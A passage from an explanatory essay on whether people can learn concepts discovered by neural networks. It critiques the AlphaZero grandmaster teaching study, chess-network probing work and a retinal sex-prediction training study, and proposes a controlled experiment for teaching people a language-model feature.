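| Grandmaster 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Grandmaster 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Grandmaster 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Grandmaster 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

On the concept with the queen sacrifice, the player went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. The players praised the ideas as "clever" and "very nice", and called some of them "something new" or "not natural". They also found the puzzles difficult, and one called a solution a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

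Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for any spread that fits their published counts. The gain could still be statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.02 at best. But if we count only whether each score rose or fell, at least 8 rises out of 10 changes would happen by luck about 5.5% of the time. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that firm statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

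### Learning or practice

All four grandmasters received the teaching, with no untaught group for comparison, and a bigger sample wouldn't solve that problem. They may have improved because they had just spent hours on strange positions, or because they had learned that the natural move was usually wrong and so looked longer at surprising moves such as queen sacrifices.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the teaching may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves. They argue that players at this level routinely look for such moves when they analyze a position, so priming should affect them less than weaker players. This seems plausible for ordinary analysis, but Grandmaster 1 missed all 12 puzzles in the first test, so this player's usual search for surprising moves evidently wasn't finding AlphaZero's.

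The experiment with the student network had a suitable control, because another copy learned from random positions. The human study could have added a similar control without recruiting more champions by giving each player a few extra puzzles, before and after teaching, on concepts taught only to the other players. If scores rose as much on those puzzles as on the concepts the player had studied, the player had learned to expect surprises rather than learned particular concepts. The extra puzzles would have taken more time from players who had little to spare.

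### Old ideas in new combinations

The players' comments and Schut and colleagues' own analysis suggest that most of the ideas in the concepts were familiar. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, for example, are both old ideas. Schut and colleagues say that the concepts often combine known ideas in ways that depart from human principles. They suspect that people have stronger habits about which ideas apply to which positions, while AlphaZero puts less weight on material and switches more easily between the two sides of the board. Their definition of superhuman knowledge includes new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, so a new combination of familiar ideas qualifies.

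They give three reasons why a resemblance to known ideas doesn't make a concept old:

- A concept can be new because it applies familiar principles to particular arrangements of pieces, which bring their own considerations.
- Any description in words will resemble existing concepts, because words come from existing ideas. A truly novel concept might need a new term.
- Their method doesn't produce a description, so there is no text whose novelty anyone could judge.

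The point about combinations is reasonable. A fork in chess is only a double attack, but beginners still have to learn to see it. The point about words is harder to assess. If every description of a new concept must sound familiar, then sounding familiar isn't evidence against novelty, and we need some other observation that would be. One option is to give strong players the best available description, with no examples. If they do as well on new puzzles as players who studied the prototypes, familiar words were enough to teach the concept.

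### How far human concepts cover chess networks

We would also expect new combinations of known ideas if AlphaZero had already learned most human chess concepts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for these concepts with sparse linear probes (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021). The concepts ranged from simple ones, such as whether a pawn has passed all the enemy pawns that could stop it, to mobility and overall evaluations of a position. Many could be predicted more accurately from the network's activations than from its input, which suggests that the network computes them. When they repeated the analysis on another training run, the concepts developed very similarly.

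Since AlphaZero trained without any human games, it must have found these concepts because they are useful for playing chess. It also seems to have started relying on them in a recognizable order. Early in training, material was the main predictor of its evaluation of a position, and king safety and mobility became important only much later.

The probes matched the network only partly, and McGrath and colleagues found that the positions with large errors had features in common. The unmatched part might contain concepts that people lack. It might also reflect differences between AlphaZero's version of mobility and the formula human programmers wrote for it, or information that linear probes can't detect. McGrath and colleagues point out that probing shows that a human concept correlates with the activations, but not that the network uses the concept.

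Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different kind of network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They probed it for six human concepts, including control of the center and knight outposts. Sparse vectors similar to those of Schut and colleagues detected the concepts with 77% to 86% accuracy on standard chess. Accuracy was highest in the early layers and typically fell to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the later layers "drift toward alien representations".

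A more ordinary explanation is that the later layers have to produce a move, and once the network has used center control to choose one, it may no longer need to keep track of it. The probes show that six familiar concepts become harder to read, but they don't show that any unfamiliar concept replaces them.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the network on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces so that memorized openings are useless. Probes trained on standard chess were less accurate on Chess960. They give the drop as 10–20% in their abstract, but their listed results show drops of 1 to 12 percentage points. For control of the center, accuracy with the sparse vectors fell from 77% to 73%. Some loss is unsurprising because the network plays much worse at Chess960, and the probes still recognized most of the examples.

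This suggests that a novel concept in a language model is likely to build on familiar ones rather than belong to a separate vocabulary, so researchers could easily mistake it for one of the concepts it builds on.

### Telling sex from a retina

Another teaching study had a much larger sample and used images instead of chess. Ophthalmologists can't normally tell whether a photograph of a healthy retina comes from a man or a woman, but Korot, Pontikos and colleagues found that neural networks can, in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021). *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* cites two such networks. Given a random image from a man and another from a woman, one network would correctly tell which was which 93% of the time, and the other 97%.

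In 2023, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out what a network sees and teach it to doctors. They worked in stages, with separate images for each:

1. They trained and tested a network on 4,746 images of healthy eyes.
2. They studied visualizations of what influenced the network, and wrote down 14 possible differences between male and female retinas.
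3. They measured each difference on 100 new images. Nine were statistically significant.
4. They measured those nine again on another 400 images, with a correction for testing several at once. Five held up.

In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and nodes, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was also darker.

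Delavari and colleagues then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people without medical expertise. Before training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or the non-experts. After a brief training session on the new features, they improved by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect.

So people can learn to see something that no expert could see until a network showed it was there. But each of the five features can be described in words that ophthalmologists already use. They knew what vessel length was, for example, but nobody knew that it differs between the sexes. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* also reports that earlier work, using only measurements known to clinicians, ranked pairs of young adults correctly about 78% of the time. In the terms used for language models, the doctors learned a previously unknown fact about familiar concepts.

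The study also doesn't show that the doctors learned the network's concepts. Delavari and colleagues used the visualizations only as inspiration, then tested their own hypotheses about eyes. The five differences are real, but the network might rely mostly on others. If the network has a novel concept, it is more likely to be in what the five features don't explain.

### An experiment for a language-model feature

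Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on an unreadable feature of a language model. It would need no special equipment, and ordinary readers could take part. The following design is one way to run it.

A teaching experiment starts with a feature that has already passed the replication, intervention and prediction tests, such as the invented one that is active at certain points in contracts, folk tales and bug reports. Researchers collect passages in which the feature is active and passages in which it isn't, matched for topic, length and source. Some of the inactive passages should activate features with similar directions. Before showing the passages to anyone, the researchers try to sort them with simple rules based on single words, punctuation or position in the text. If a rule succeeds, they replace the passages that make it work, since people might otherwise learn the rule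 instead of the concept.

Then assign people at random to four groups:

| Group | Teaching material | What its results show |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate** | 200 labelled passages for the unreadable feature | Whether people can learn it |
| **Random feature** | 200 labelled passages for a feature from a random dictionary | How much people improve through practice or by learning an arbitrary pattern |
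| **Description** | The best existing description of the unreadable feature, without examples | Whether familiar words are enough |
| **Familiar concept** | 200 labelled passages for a readable feature, with its name withheld | Whether this way of teaching works |

The random feature should come from a dictionary whose encoder stayed random, because a dictionary with frozen directions still learns when its features should be active. As with other baselines, researchers should match the random feature to the candidate in how often it is active and in the variety of tokens it is active on.

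People in the groups with examples guess whether the feature is active in each passage and then see the answer. Afterwards, everyone judges 40 new passages without feedback. A coin toss decides whether each new passage is one where the feature is active, so a guess has a 50% chance of being right. Some of the new passages should come from kinds of text that weren't in the lessons, such as sermons or recipes.

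The probability of getting at least 26 right by guessing is:

$$P(X\ge 26)=\sum_{j=26}^{40}\binom{40}{j}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{40}\approx 0.04$$

Twenty-six is therefore a reasonable pass mark for one person chosen in advance. Someone whose true accuracy is 70% would reach it about 81% of the time, but someone at 60% only about 32% of the time. A test of forty judgments is therefore long enough to detect a clear grasp of the concept, but will often miss a slight one.

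The pass mark is less useful for a group. If 20 people all guess, there is a 56% chance that at least one gets 26 or more, so a researcher who reported only the best learner would often announce a success. Comparing group averages is better. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, 20 people per group would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points.

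The random-feature group should take two tests, one on its own feature and one on the candidate. Suppose the candidate group averages 68% on the candidate, while the random-feature group averages 58% on its own feature and 54% on the candidate. The 54% includes any gain from practice with this sort of task, and the 58% shows how well people can learn a pattern that the model never learned in training. The candidate group's lead over both scores would be evidence that the group learned something specific to the candidate.

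### Using the concept as well as recognizing it

Recognition alone is a fairly weak test, because a person can sort passages correctly using a cue that usually accompanies the concept. The chess study avoided this problem by asking players to find moves, but the retinal study tested only recognition. For a language-model feature, researchers could add two tests of use.

In one test, people read a passage and predict which of two continuations the model assigns a higher probability. The researchers include only pairs for which removing the feature reverses the model's ranking, so that someone who has learned the concept has information that other readers lack. The untaught groups are essential here because ordinary reading skill may be enough to answer many of the pairs correctly.

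In the other test, people edit a passage where the feature is inactive to make it active without changing the topic. The researchers run each edited passage through the model and record the feature's activation. They should compare the results with those from the random-feature group, because any edit changes the activations somewhat. Someone who has learned only a few telltale phrases may succeed by inserting them, so the rules could forbid phrases from the lessons.

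A person who passes both tests can do more than someone who merely knows a neologism that produces the right behavior in the model.

### Why success doesn't show novelty

People often learn familiar concepts from examples. In *Impact of a short online course*, 43 people in Vietnam who graded eye images for diabetic disease learned to recognize optic nerves damaged by glaucoma. Their average score rose from 33.3% to 55.8%, close to the 58.7% of local ophthalmologists. The gain of 22.5 percentage points is about the same as the grandmasters' 22, but doctors have long known this concept. *The Effect of Education on the Assessment of Optic Nerve Head Photographs* found small gains from training even among glaucoma specialists, who already knew the concept.

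If people learn a candidate concept, it is probably not a dictionary failure. It may still not be new, because linguists, lawyers or programmers may already have a name for the pattern.

Comparing the description group with the people who studied the examples helps somewhat. If the description group does as well, the existing description was adequate and the feature is not a novel concept. If it does worse, the people who learned from the examples can write their own descriptions for a new group to use without seeing any examples. If one of these descriptions works at once, the explainer had missed something that people could already express. Researchers should also show the passages to specialists in several fields and ask whether they recognize the pattern.

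If the learners succeed but nobody can write a description that works, the case for novelty is stronger but not conclusive, because people have plenty of ordinary knowledge they can't put into words. Most people can recognize a friend's face but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out of a crowd. To support a claim of novelty, researchers would also want to see that people needed practice, that untaught specialists couldn't do the task, and that the feature still improved predictions after the learners' descriptions were added to the list of named concepts.

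### Why failure is ambiguous

People might fail to learn the candidate because the lessons were too short, the passages left out the relevant context, or the researchers recruited the wrong people, so failure doesn't necessarily mean the candidate is a dictionary failure or an alien concept. Players scored lower after teaching on two of the 13 chess concepts, but with about four puzzles in each test, we can't tell whether the concepts or the last puzzles were too hard. Schut and colleagues suggest that players might learn more with unlimited time, or if they could try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds. Readers could similarly type passages into a language model and watch the feature's activation.

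The familiar-concept group can show whether the lessons were at fault. If its members also fail to learn a concept they already have under another name, the teaching method is too weak to support any conclusion about the candidate. The familiar concept needs to be about as difficult as the candidate, though, and it is hard to judge the difficulty of a concept that nobody understands.

Researchers could also train a different language model to sort the passages, as the chess study did with its student network, using the same 200 examples that people saw and testing it on the same 40 new passages. If this model also fails, the examples may not contain enough information for anyone to learn from. If it succeeds where people fail, the passages do contain a learnable pattern, but it could be a trivial one that people are bad at noticing, such as a slight difference in how often commas appear.
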